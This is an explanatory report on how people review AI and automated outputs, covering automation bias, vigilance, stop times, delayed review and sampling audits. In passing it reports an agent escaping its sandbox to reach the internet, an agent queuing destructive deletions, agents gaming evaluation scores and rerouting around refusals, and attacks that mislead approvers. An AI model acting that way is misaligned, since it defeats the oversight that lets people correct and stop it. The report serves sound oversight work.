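Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its gauges, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was usually right, and the researchers told the students that the gauges were always right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the critical events. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, and they followed its recommendations about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted them.

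Doctors who take advice from language models show a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups, and each physician worked through six written cases. One group could consult language model advice that was correct on every case, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors on three. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 85% in the group with correct advice and 73% in the group with flawed advice, even though all the physicians had taken a course on using AI critically.

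Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms after being told that an AI system had suggested a category for each one. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced readers. So even very experienced readers lost almost half of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a reviewer is supposed to catch the error.

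An approval prompt works partly like such a suggestion, because the agent has already chosen the command and the easiest response is to agree. The prompt may also contain too little information for the person to judge the command independently. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and people's files and counts 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Prompts show the command rather than its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

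Sometimes the information a reviewer needs isn't on the screen, so even an alert, independent expert has to guess. One prompt in the scalex.dev game involved a settings file in which some developers keep secret keys. Whether the command was dangerous depended on the developer's set-up, and many players disagreed with the official answer.

People under pressure have little reason to look for those facts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that tool makers shouldn't read repeated approvals as growing trust, because the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. It also notes that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, so an action that a person stopped may return in a different form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear approvers down or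 to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Does attention always run down?

The decline over Anthropic's sessions resembles what psychologists call the **vigilance decrement**, a fall in detection over time. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that.

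The decline in reviewers' performance over time has shaped working rules. English laboratories that screened cervical samples had to give staff a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airports limit how long a screener can look at X-ray images without a break. If the decline is universal, any plan to have people review everything needs short shifts and frequent rotation.

The largest test in real work did not find that reviewers miss more as they go on. In English breast screening, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if both readers go through a batch in the same order, they will be least alert for the same women. If one reads the batch backwards, an alert reader should see every case. Based on earlier records, they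 expected reversing the order to find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women screened.

The researchers randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres, to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. The detection rate was 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference well within chance. The two readers also disagreed no more often when they read in opposite orders, although more disagreement would be expected if they were losing focus at different points.

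One possible explanation was that the batches of 40 cases, which take 20 to 30 minutes to read, were too short for much of a decline to set in. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used the same trial's data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours of work for most of them. The share of cancers they found stayed level. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, so they raised fewer false alarms. A Norwegian study, however, found a small fall in detection over the first 100 cases, about 5% in relative terms, so the result may depend on how a screening programme operates.

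Several differences may explain why radar operators' performance declines over time when mammogram readers' doesn't. A blip on a radar screen disappears, while a mammogram stays until the reader has finished with it. Readers also set their own pace and choose their own breaks. Unlike laboratory volunteers watching for clock jumps, they know that a miss has real consequences. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a small airport study in which screeners controlled the timing of the images, and performance declined only when the workload was high.

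The trial shows that people can review everything, find rare problems and sustain that performance. The programme detected 8,761 cancers at screening, and another 2,046 were found over the next three years. Even if all of the later cancers had been visible at screening, the programme caught about 81% of the total, when only about 1 woman in 100 had one. The trial doesn't show that people are good at reviewing AI outputs, because these readers examined the original images with no machine recommendation to agree with, and the comparison of reading orders tested only the effect of time on task.

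The readers had unusually good conditions. They had all the evidence in front of them, which is partly why the median case took only 36 seconds. They read at least 5,000 cases a year, audited their results against their colleagues', and worked in pairs, with arbitration when they disagreed. They also cleared about 96% of the women, close to the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, so you can tell little from an approval rate about whether reviewers are paying attention.

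Strictly speaking, mammogram reading is time-buffered review, since the results go out only after the readers have finished, and that may be one reason it works. Most of the features that seem to protect these readers are hard to provide when an agent is waiting for an answer, and even harder when the agent proceeds without waiting.

### Watching, and the time budget

Some developers have stopped relying on approval and instead watch the agent work, interrupting it when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) finds that developers who monitor agents this way review approval requests less closely. A manager who assumes both safeguards work at full strength will therefore overestimate the protection. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions, so most would have little record to check if they missed something while watching.

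Watching can prevent harm only if it satisfies a simple inequality:

t_notice + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

Here t_notice is the time from the start of the fault until a person notices it, t_decide is the time the person takes to decide what to do, and t_act is the time from then until the system has stopped. Their sum must fit within t_harm, the time from the start of the fault until the damage is done. Where damage builds up gradually, the sum determines how much occurs.

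In 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response because it worried about false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

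Nobody can respond to a warning in 0.2 seconds, so the operator had to see the danger herself, but she was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But that would have required constantly watching a car that nearly always drove itself without trouble.

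The Board blamed the operator's inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. Anyone who relies on a human monitor has to check that the person is paying attention, which in this case meant reviewing some of the operators' work afterward.

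**Knight Capital, 2012.** Here the people had more time, and they lost it at different stages. Staff at Knight, a US trading firm, had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. When the market opened on 1 August, obsolete code on the eighth began sending large numbers of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013), which is about $10 million a minute.

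Knight's staff could have noticed the error well before it caused any loss. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began at 9:30, engineers tried to find the cause while the system was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the obsolete code on those servers too, which sent out even more unintended orders.

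Knight's staff had the authority to intervene and several minutes to prevent most of the damage, but no procedure for stopping first and diagnosing afterwards. A rule such as "if unexplained orders exceed this amount, disconnect the router" would have cut the decision time, t_decide, to almost zero. Such a rule works only if managers agree beforehand that stopping by mistake is acceptable, because someone who has to justify a shutdown will look for the cause first.

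### Thirty-five seconds to stop

A recent case at OpenAI shows how much the stages can differ. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and sent questions to a public chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through. An employee acknowledged the alert within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

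Noticing therefore took about 15 minutes, and deciding and acting took nearly ten times as long. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months.

Since then OpenAI has shortened the last stage. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the 35 seconds is a maximum, counted from when the system receives the stop order. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the models it covers until service returns. This default is sensible because a stop system that fails unnoticed is worse than having no such system.

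The 35 seconds covers only t_act, and for a car that is already six times too long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports a target for noticing, which is an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert took the full 30 minutes, making the stop instantaneous would shorten the total by less than 2%, even before counting the time spent deciding. At Knight's rate of loss, the 35 seconds would cost about $6 million and the 30 minutes about $300 million.

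The faster stop still helps, because in September the slow part came after the alert, and Control Room addresses that part. OpenAI's monitoring models can also pause some jobs without waiting for a human decision. But an agent can send data out of a network in well under a minute, and no human watcher can stop that kind of harm in time. The organisation has to prevent it beforehand, with a limit the agent can't override or an approval gate that makes the agent wait.

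### When reviewing everything is worth it

Approving every output makes most sense when there are few outputs, a mistake would be serious, and the reviewer can tell from what is on the screen whether the output is right. Plans for a whole task meet these conditions better than single commands do, because there are fewer of them, each one determines many later actions, and they are in ordinary language. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of asking only about individual actions. Anthropic now prefers the automated check for most work, but still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

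In the benefits office, decisions to stop a payment might qualify. If the AI system proposes 40 of these a day, reviewing them carefully takes four of the office's 30 daily review hours. Each one could wait for a person's approval, and the screen could show the payslip beside the rule. The reviewer could record a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, which should reduce automation bias but would probably take longer. If the other 1,960 decisions also had to wait for approval, reviewers would again average only 54 seconds per decision.

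Watching everything requires a different test. Someone should time a rehearsed stop, from the first sign of trouble until the system is idle, and compare that time with how fast the damage could occur. If the stop takes ten minutes and a wrong payment leaves the bank in two, a person at the dashboard can limit the number of wrong payments but can't prevent the first ones.

The other good case for full review is a new system, even one that will later produce too many outputs for people to read them all. Nobody yet knows its error rate or what its mistakes look like, and errors are probably more common early on, which helps reviewers stay alert. The benefits office could limit the AI system to 300 decisions a day for its first two weeks, so that five people can read all of them properly. Over those 3,000 decisions, at a 1% error rate and a 75% catch rate, the reviewers would find about 22 serious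 mistakes, enough to show whether misread payslips are a recurring problem. The office should set the end date and the error rate it will accept before the trial starts. Otherwise the volume will rise while staff are still required to read everything, and the reviews will gradually become a formality.

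## What does delaying review gain, and what does it cost?

"Delayed review" can mean time-buffered review, in which outputs are held so reviewers can stop errors before they take effect, or after-the-fact review, which can only limit or repair the damage. A benefits office that reviews Monday's decisions on Tuesday is doing time-buffered review only if it holds the decision letters until the review is done.

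### How many errors get out first

With after-the-fact review, the number of wrong outputs in effect by the time anyone looks is

E = V × e × D

where V is the number of outputs per day, e is the share that are wrong, and D is the number of days between reviews. If the benefits office reviews its 2,000 daily decisions once a week, after five working days, 100 wrong ones go out first at its 1% error rate. A fortnightly review would let out 200, and each would have stood for about five working days on average instead of two and a half.

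Managers can also start from the number of wrong decisions they are willing to accept. If the office wants no more than 40 in effect before a review, it has to review at least every two days.

The formula assumes that reviewers find every error, which they won't. In a week, the five reviewers can read 1,500 of the 10,000 decisions. If they choose at random, they will read about 15 of the 100 wrong ones and, at a 75% catch rate, correct about 11. The other 89 or so stay in effect unless a claimant complains.

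The error rate can also jump. Suppose a software update makes the system misread a common type of payslip, and 5% of decisions are now wrong. With weekly review, 500 wrong decisions go out before staff check them, compared with 100 with daily review. Frequent review is therefore most valuable just after something changes. Errors with a shared cause are easier to repair, because staff can use one misread payslip to work out which other files to reopen.

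### What a hold costs

A hold also delays correct decisions, and the benefits office makes 99 of those for every wrong one. How much waiting each caught error costs depends on which decisions the office holds and which it reads:

| Arrangement | Decisions held per day | Errors caught | Decisions held per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything, read a random 300 | 2,000 | about 2 | about 890 |
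| Hold everything, read 300 exceptions | 2,000 | 9 | about 220 |
| Hold only the 300 exceptions and read them all | 300 | 9 | about 33 |

Holding everything makes 1,700 people a day wait for a decision that nobody reads.

A hold doesn't add reviewing hours either. If the office holds every decision until someone has read it, the backlog grows by 1,700 decisions a day. After one week, 8,500 are waiting, and clearing them would take another 28 working days even if no new ones arrived.

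A hold does help when work arrives unevenly. Suppose the system flags 450 exceptions on Mondays and 240 a day for the rest of the working week. The weekly total of 1,410 is within the reviewers' capacity of 1,500, but with a same-day deadline they would have to skip or rush 150 of Monday's cases. If the office holds exceptions until the end of the next working day, the reviewers can read all of them properly and clear the backlog by Thursday.

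Information can also become out of date during the wait. A claimant may change jobs while a decision sits in the queue, so the reviewer checks it against circumstances that no longer apply. In software, colleagues keep changing the main code while a pull request waits, and its author may be working on something else by the time a reviewer asks a question.

### Reading in batches

The best evidence on how delaying review affects reviewers comes from breast screening, where clinics can read mammograms while the woman waits or save them to read in a batch without interruption. In most studies, readers raise fewer false alarms when they work in batches and find about as many cancers.

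An early comparison by Sujata Ghate and colleagues, which AuntMinnie's *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification* describes, covered 3,441 examinations read while patients waited and 3,932 read in batches. Radiologists recalled significantly more women for further tests when they read immediately. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) found the same in a larger set of records, both for standard mammograms and for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version:

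| | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, batch | 9,832 | 9.98% | 4.27 |
| Standard, interrupted | 49,496 | 11.3% | 4.44 |
| Tomosynthesis, batch | 7,075 | 6.98% | 5.37 |
| Tomosynthesis, interrupted | 24,380 | 8.30% | 5.41 |

Batch reading spared about 13 women in every 1,000 a recall. The differences in cancers found were within chance.

These comparisons use past records, so the batches may have contained different patients or gone to different readers. *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care* (Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem with an experiment. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, 25 of which showed subtle cancers, both with and without interruptions. With interruptions, the share of cases they recalled rose from 31.4% to 35.4%, and their accuracy fell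 from 73.6% to 69.5%. They also felt busier and more tired.

A Boston hospital saw a similar pattern when it switched from live to batch reading during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates*, recalls fell most among the readers who had previously flagged the most women. But *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics* (2019) found no significant difference in recalls or cancer detection after adjusting for factors such as age and breast density. Immediate reading also lets a woman have any extra images taken during the same visit.

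Readers may need a few cases to settle in. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed 121,652 examinations. After adjustment for differences between cases and readers, the false-alarm rate fell from 11.5% on the first case of a batch to 9.4% after three, with no significant change in the share of cancers found. A break seems to partly reverse this settling-in effect. In the English trial data, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the day. The rate fell as they worked, but rose back to about 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more.

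Reviewers may miss more in very long batches. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), the Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings mentioned earlier, estimated that readers flagged 88.6% of cancers at the tenth case in a batch and 85.9% at the 150th. These percentages count only cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, so the true catch rates were lower. False alarms also fell, from 5.4% to 4.3%. Both changes would make sense if readers gradually become less willing to call anything abnormal.

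This suggests that holding AI outputs to give reviewers protected reading time will mainly reduce how many correct outputs they question. It probably won't raise the catch rate much. Fewer false alarms are still useful, because each one at the benefits office means another letter to the claimant and a longer wait.

A hold offers other advantages that these studies don't test. Reviewers can put 40 refusals under the same rule side by side and notice the one that differs. A supervisor can send a self-employed claimant's file to the person who understands business accounts. Someone can phone an employer about an odd payslip and wait for the answer. All of these should help reviewers find more errors, but only if staff use the time to do them.

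### Cigna's batches of denials

The US health insurer Cigna had time for review but, according to press reports, barely used it. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company records, that Cigna doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

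The 300,000 denials took 100 hours in total at 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 30,000 hours at six minutes each. There was no medical reason to hurry, since the patients had already had their tests and only the payment was pending. But the company tracked how many cases each doctor cleared and sent out monthly scorecards. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months.

Reviewers can handle many outputs in one session, but the software should make them open and decide on each one separately. A radiologist reading a batch of mammograms still has to look at each woman's images, while Cigna's doctors could reportedly sign off a whole batch at once. Reviewers can still click through quickly when they have to open each output, so managers also need to look at the time spent.

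Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. ProPublica could not establish how many of the claims that went through PxDx were approved.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and the courts have not yet settled how carefully its doctors reviewed these insurance claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue, including the claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. On a motion to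 dismiss, a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to a valid legal claim if they were true.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027.

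### What to decide before the hold starts

An organisation should settle three things before it holds its first output, because staff with a full queue will otherwise settle them under pressure.

A hold should last long enough for reviewers to get the evidence they usually need. If employers take two days to answer a question about a payslip, a four-hour hold will end before the reviewer gets a reply. The upper limit depends on how soon the wait starts to hurt people or the information goes out of date.

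Some cases are urgent, such as a claimant facing eviction, so somebody needs the power to release a decision before the delay ends. That person should record a reason each time, and preferably shouldn't have a performance rating that depends on clearing the queue.

The organisation has to choose between a veto, which releases outputs that nobody has reviewed when time runs out, and an approval gate, which blocks them. The right choice depends on whether wrongly releasing an output is worse than wrongly blocking it, and one office may need both. The benefits office could release new awards when the hold expires but block decisions to stop a payment. Claimants would then have money while the office catches up, although it might have to recover some overpayments later. The log should mark anything released unread as unreviewed, so that staff can check it afterwards and don't count it towards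 coverage.

UK law limits when and for how long banks can delay a payment to review it. A bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let the payer's bank take up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank can use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and decide whether to pay.

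The hold applies only to exceptions, so most payments go through at normal speed. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges, which gives it a reason not to hold payments carelessly. To judge whether the rule works, a regulator would need to know how many held payments were fraudulent, how many of those the bank stopped, and how many honest customers had to wait.

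### Agents that work overnight

Coding agent workflows often combine a hold with after-the-fact review. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. The agents try to improve scores on the company's evaluation metrics, and by morning they return finished pull requests for engineers to review.

The proposed code is on hold until an engineer accepts it, but the commands the agent runs overnight take effect immediately. The morning review comes only after they have run, so until then Nuro relies on the automated check described earlier.

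Anthropic describes a long session in which an agent used by its own staff tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. The check stopped the agent before it did this damage. If an engineer had instead reviewed the log the next morning, they could only have worked out what was lost.

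The engineer also receives a whole night's work at once. A wrong assumption at 11 p.m. may affect everything the agent did afterwards, and it's tempting to accept a finished change rather than throw it away. An agent working to raise a score may have done so without improving the product, so the reviewer needs to check how the score rose. Anthropic's examples come from a product announcement, which gives no figures on how many faults the morning reviewers catch. The engineer could probably reduce these problems by approving the agent's plan in the evening and asking for several small pull requests instead of one large one.

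### Feedback that arrives weeks later

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent a university term following eight tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's outputs after the fact. The tutors worked on a statistics course where 159 students used the assistant. Each tutor had to read the logs of at least five conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

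There were 2,493 interactions over the term, too many for anyone to review live. If all eight tutors met the minimum for 12 weeks and never read the same conversation twice, they would have covered 480 conversations. That is about 19% of the total, if each interaction was a separate conversation.

The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so the assistant changed only once, in week nine. The new instructions told it to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints. A student who received too much help in week two did not benefit from this change, however promptly a tutor read the conversation. For a recurring fault, D in the exposure formula should therefore run until someone fixes it, not just until someone notices it.

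The tutors found the work repetitive, and several called it tiring or boring. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. They disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can't resolve this disagreement, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer.

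The researchers added several features for the last few weeks. Tutors liked being able to filter the conversations and share interesting ones with each other, and some used a new option to message the affected student directly. But the tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered.

The study had only eight participants and didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it shows what the work was like but not how well it protected students. Its findings are still a reason to tell reviewers what happened to the problems they reported, and to set a deadline for fixing them.

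### Can the mistake be undone?

Whether to hold outputs for review or review them afterward depends mostly on how much of the harm from errors can be repaired later. Let h be the harm from one error that a later correction can't repair, and w the harm from delaying one output. If the benefits office holds its 300 exceptions and catches 9 errors, the hold is worthwhile when 9h is greater than 300w, which means h is more than about 33 times w. If it holds all 2,000 decisions to catch the same 9 errors, h has to be more than about 220 times w.

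Wrongly stopping a payment could easily pass the first test, because the claimant may miss three weeks' rent, while a one-day hold does little harm if the old payment continues during it. A letter with the wrong office phone number would fail the test, because staff can send a corrected one the next day, leaving few lasting effects.

A right of appeal doesn't by itself make a decision reversible. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand without another look, right or wrong. One patient who did appeal, himself a doctor, had been refused payment for a $350 blood test. His internal appeal failed, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. An organisation that relies on later correction should look for errors itself instead of waiting for the people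 affected to find them.

If an output can't be held back or undone, neither kind of delay works, and the organisation has to set limits before the system acts. But sometimes the organisation can make the output easier to undo. A company can have its agents move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. The benefits office could keep paying people for a week after sending a letter saying their payments will stop. If a reviewer or the claimant spots a mistake within that week, the claimant doesn't miss a payment.

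## What can a sample reveal about outputs nobody read?

If the benefits office gives its five reviewers a random 300 of its 2,000 daily decisions, the other 1,700 take effect unread. The office can use the sample to estimate how often the AI system is wrong across all 2,000 decisions, and to correct the wrong decisions in the sample. When reviewers read only a small share of the decisions, the sample works well only for estimating the error rate.

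Careful review of 300 randomly chosen outputs stops only about 2 of the day's 20 errors. An office that made 200,000 decisions a day and read 300 would stop about one error in 900. But it would estimate its error rate about as precisely as the smaller office does, because precision depends mainly on how many outputs people read and hardly at all on how many exist.

A day's reviews give only a rough estimate of the error rate, so managers who react to each day's count will mostly be reacting to chance. If reviewers find three errors in a day's 300 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. With 15 errors in a week's 1,500 outputs, the interval narrows to between 0.6% and 1.6%, and with 60 errors in four weeks' 6,000 outputs, it narrows to between 0.8% and 1.3%.

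### The chance of seeing an error

Suppose each output has a probability p of being wrong. The chance that all n outputs in a random sample are correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 1%, a daily sample of 300 outputs contains three errors on average and at least one on about 95% of days.

Rarer errors are much harder to find this way. Suppose that once in 10,000 decisions the system confuses two claimants with the same name and sends one person's medical details to the other. A day's sample has about a 3% chance of including such a case. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the office needs about 30,000 reviews, which takes 100 working days. By then the system will have made about 20 of these errors. If even one is unacceptable, the office needs a limit or an approval gate for letters with medical details, because sampling will find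 the error too late.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. After 300 reviews without an error, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That still allows up to 20 wrong decisions a day, so a day with no errors in the sample is no evidence that the system has improved. To support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, reviewers would need 3,000 reviews without an error, or about 4,700 with one error.

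### When the reviewers are wrong too

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they read. At a catch rate of 75%, the chance of finding at least one error in a day falls from 95% to 90%. The rule of three becomes 3/(n × catch rate), so 300 reviews that find no errors rule out only error rates above 1.3%.

Reviewers also mark some correct outputs as wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for both kinds of mistake. Rewritten in terms of errors, it is

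p = (m − f)/(d − f)

where m is the share of outputs that reviewers mark as wrong, d is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject. If the benefits reviewers never raise false alarms, they will mark 0.75% of decisions as wrong, and dividing by 75% gives the true rate of 1%. But if they also reject 1% of correct decisions, they will mark 1.74% as wrong, and the system will look almost twice as bad as it is. Since 99% of the decisions are correct, even a low false-alarm rate can outweigh the missed errors.

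To use the correction, the office has to measure d and f separately, perhaps by having a senior panel decide the right answer for a set of cases. Uncertainty about those two rates carries over into the estimate, and reading more outputs doesn't remove it.

### Choosing where to look

Most outputs in a purely random sample are easy cases. In **stratified sampling**, the office divides outputs into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of all outputs. The office can then review more outputs from the risky groups without distorting the overall estimate.

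Suppose the AI system reports low confidence in 400 of the day's decisions, 12 of which are wrong, and high confidence in the other 1,600, 8 of which are wrong. Reviewers read 200 from the first group and 100 from the second. On average, they will see 6 errors in the first and half an error in the second. Dividing 6.5 by 300 gives an error rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate of 1%. But each low-confidence case they read stands for two decisions, and each high-confidence case for 16. Weighting the errors this way gives 12 and 8, for the correct total of 20.

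How the office divides its 300 reviews also affects how precise the estimate is and how many errors reviewers stop. The middle column below gives the typical sampling error, ignoring reviewers' own mistakes:

| Low-confidence / high-confidence reviews | Typical error in the estimated rate | Errors stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 / 240 (purely random) | 0.53 points | about 2 |
| 113 / 187 (most precise) | 0.47 points | about 3 |
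| 200 / 100 | 0.57 points | about 5 |

The last split stops the most errors but gives a worse estimate of the total than no stratification. Each error that reviewers happen to find in the high-confidence group adds 16 to the estimate, and on most days they will find none there. An office that wants to both stop errors and estimate their total has to decide how much precision to give up.

Choi and colleagues found the same problem in a larger test. They simulated a human audit 5,000 times on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% of the questions correctly, and the researchers grouped its answers by its stated confidence. Splitting 200 reviews equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Splitting them in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points,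 close to the best possible 2.41. A plain random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, slightly worse than the proportional split and much better than the equal one.

The models were often far too confident, by as much as 60 points on a second test with images. This did not bias the estimates, because the audit used stated confidence only to sort the answers and relied on human review to find out how many were right.

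The best split depends on each group's error rate, which the office doesn't know in advance. Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten reviews per group, then a second round that concentrates on large groups with mixed results. The office should count the pilot cases as known and use the second round to estimate the rest, rather than simply pool the two rounds, because the pilot results influenced what people read next.

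### Can a second AI system read the remainder?

An organisation could also use its human reviews to calibrate a second AI system, then have that system judge every output. Choi and colleagues tested this approach on the text questions with 56 pairings of one model judging another. Only 6 pairings needed fewer human reviews than a plain random audit to reach the same precision, and none did on the image questions.

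A judge can be right most of the time and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would have scored about 81%. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have required about four times as many human reviews as auditing directly. Even this comparison favors the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding wrong outputs to calibrate them on. At the benefits office's 1% error rate, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 random decisions to find 50 wrong ones.

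These results concern estimating an error rate. An AI judge too unreliable for that may still help choose which cases people read.

### Samples go out of date

A sample describes the period it came from. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past audits alone can't guarantee a system's current error rate. Two situations can produce identical audit records even though the system is now always right in one and always wrong in the other. For such a guarantee, an organisation has to add an assumption about how fast things can change.

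Deng's method makes this assumption explicit by adding an allowance that grows with the age of the evidence. Suppose the benefits office assumes that the error rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a week. If a four-week-old sample showed a rate below 1.3%, the office can now claim only that it is below 1.7%. Managers set the allowance by judgment, and a software update could raise the error rate faster than they assumed.

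Collecting fresh evidence takes reviewers' time. In Deng's simulations with three sets of fraud data, the method let the system decide 67% to 84% of cases automatically, assuming risk stayed constant. People still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases, including audits of the automated ones. Running too few audits meant it took longer to show that automation was safe, but running too many used up the time that automation was supposed to save.

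### Rereading one smear in ten

For decades, US laboratories have had to recheck a sample of cervical smears, which screeners examine under a microscope for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. According to the CDC report *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, intensive media coverage of poor laboratory work in the 1980s contributed to a 1988 law on laboratory standards. The resulting rules require a second person to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that screeners report as negative before the laboratory sends out those results.

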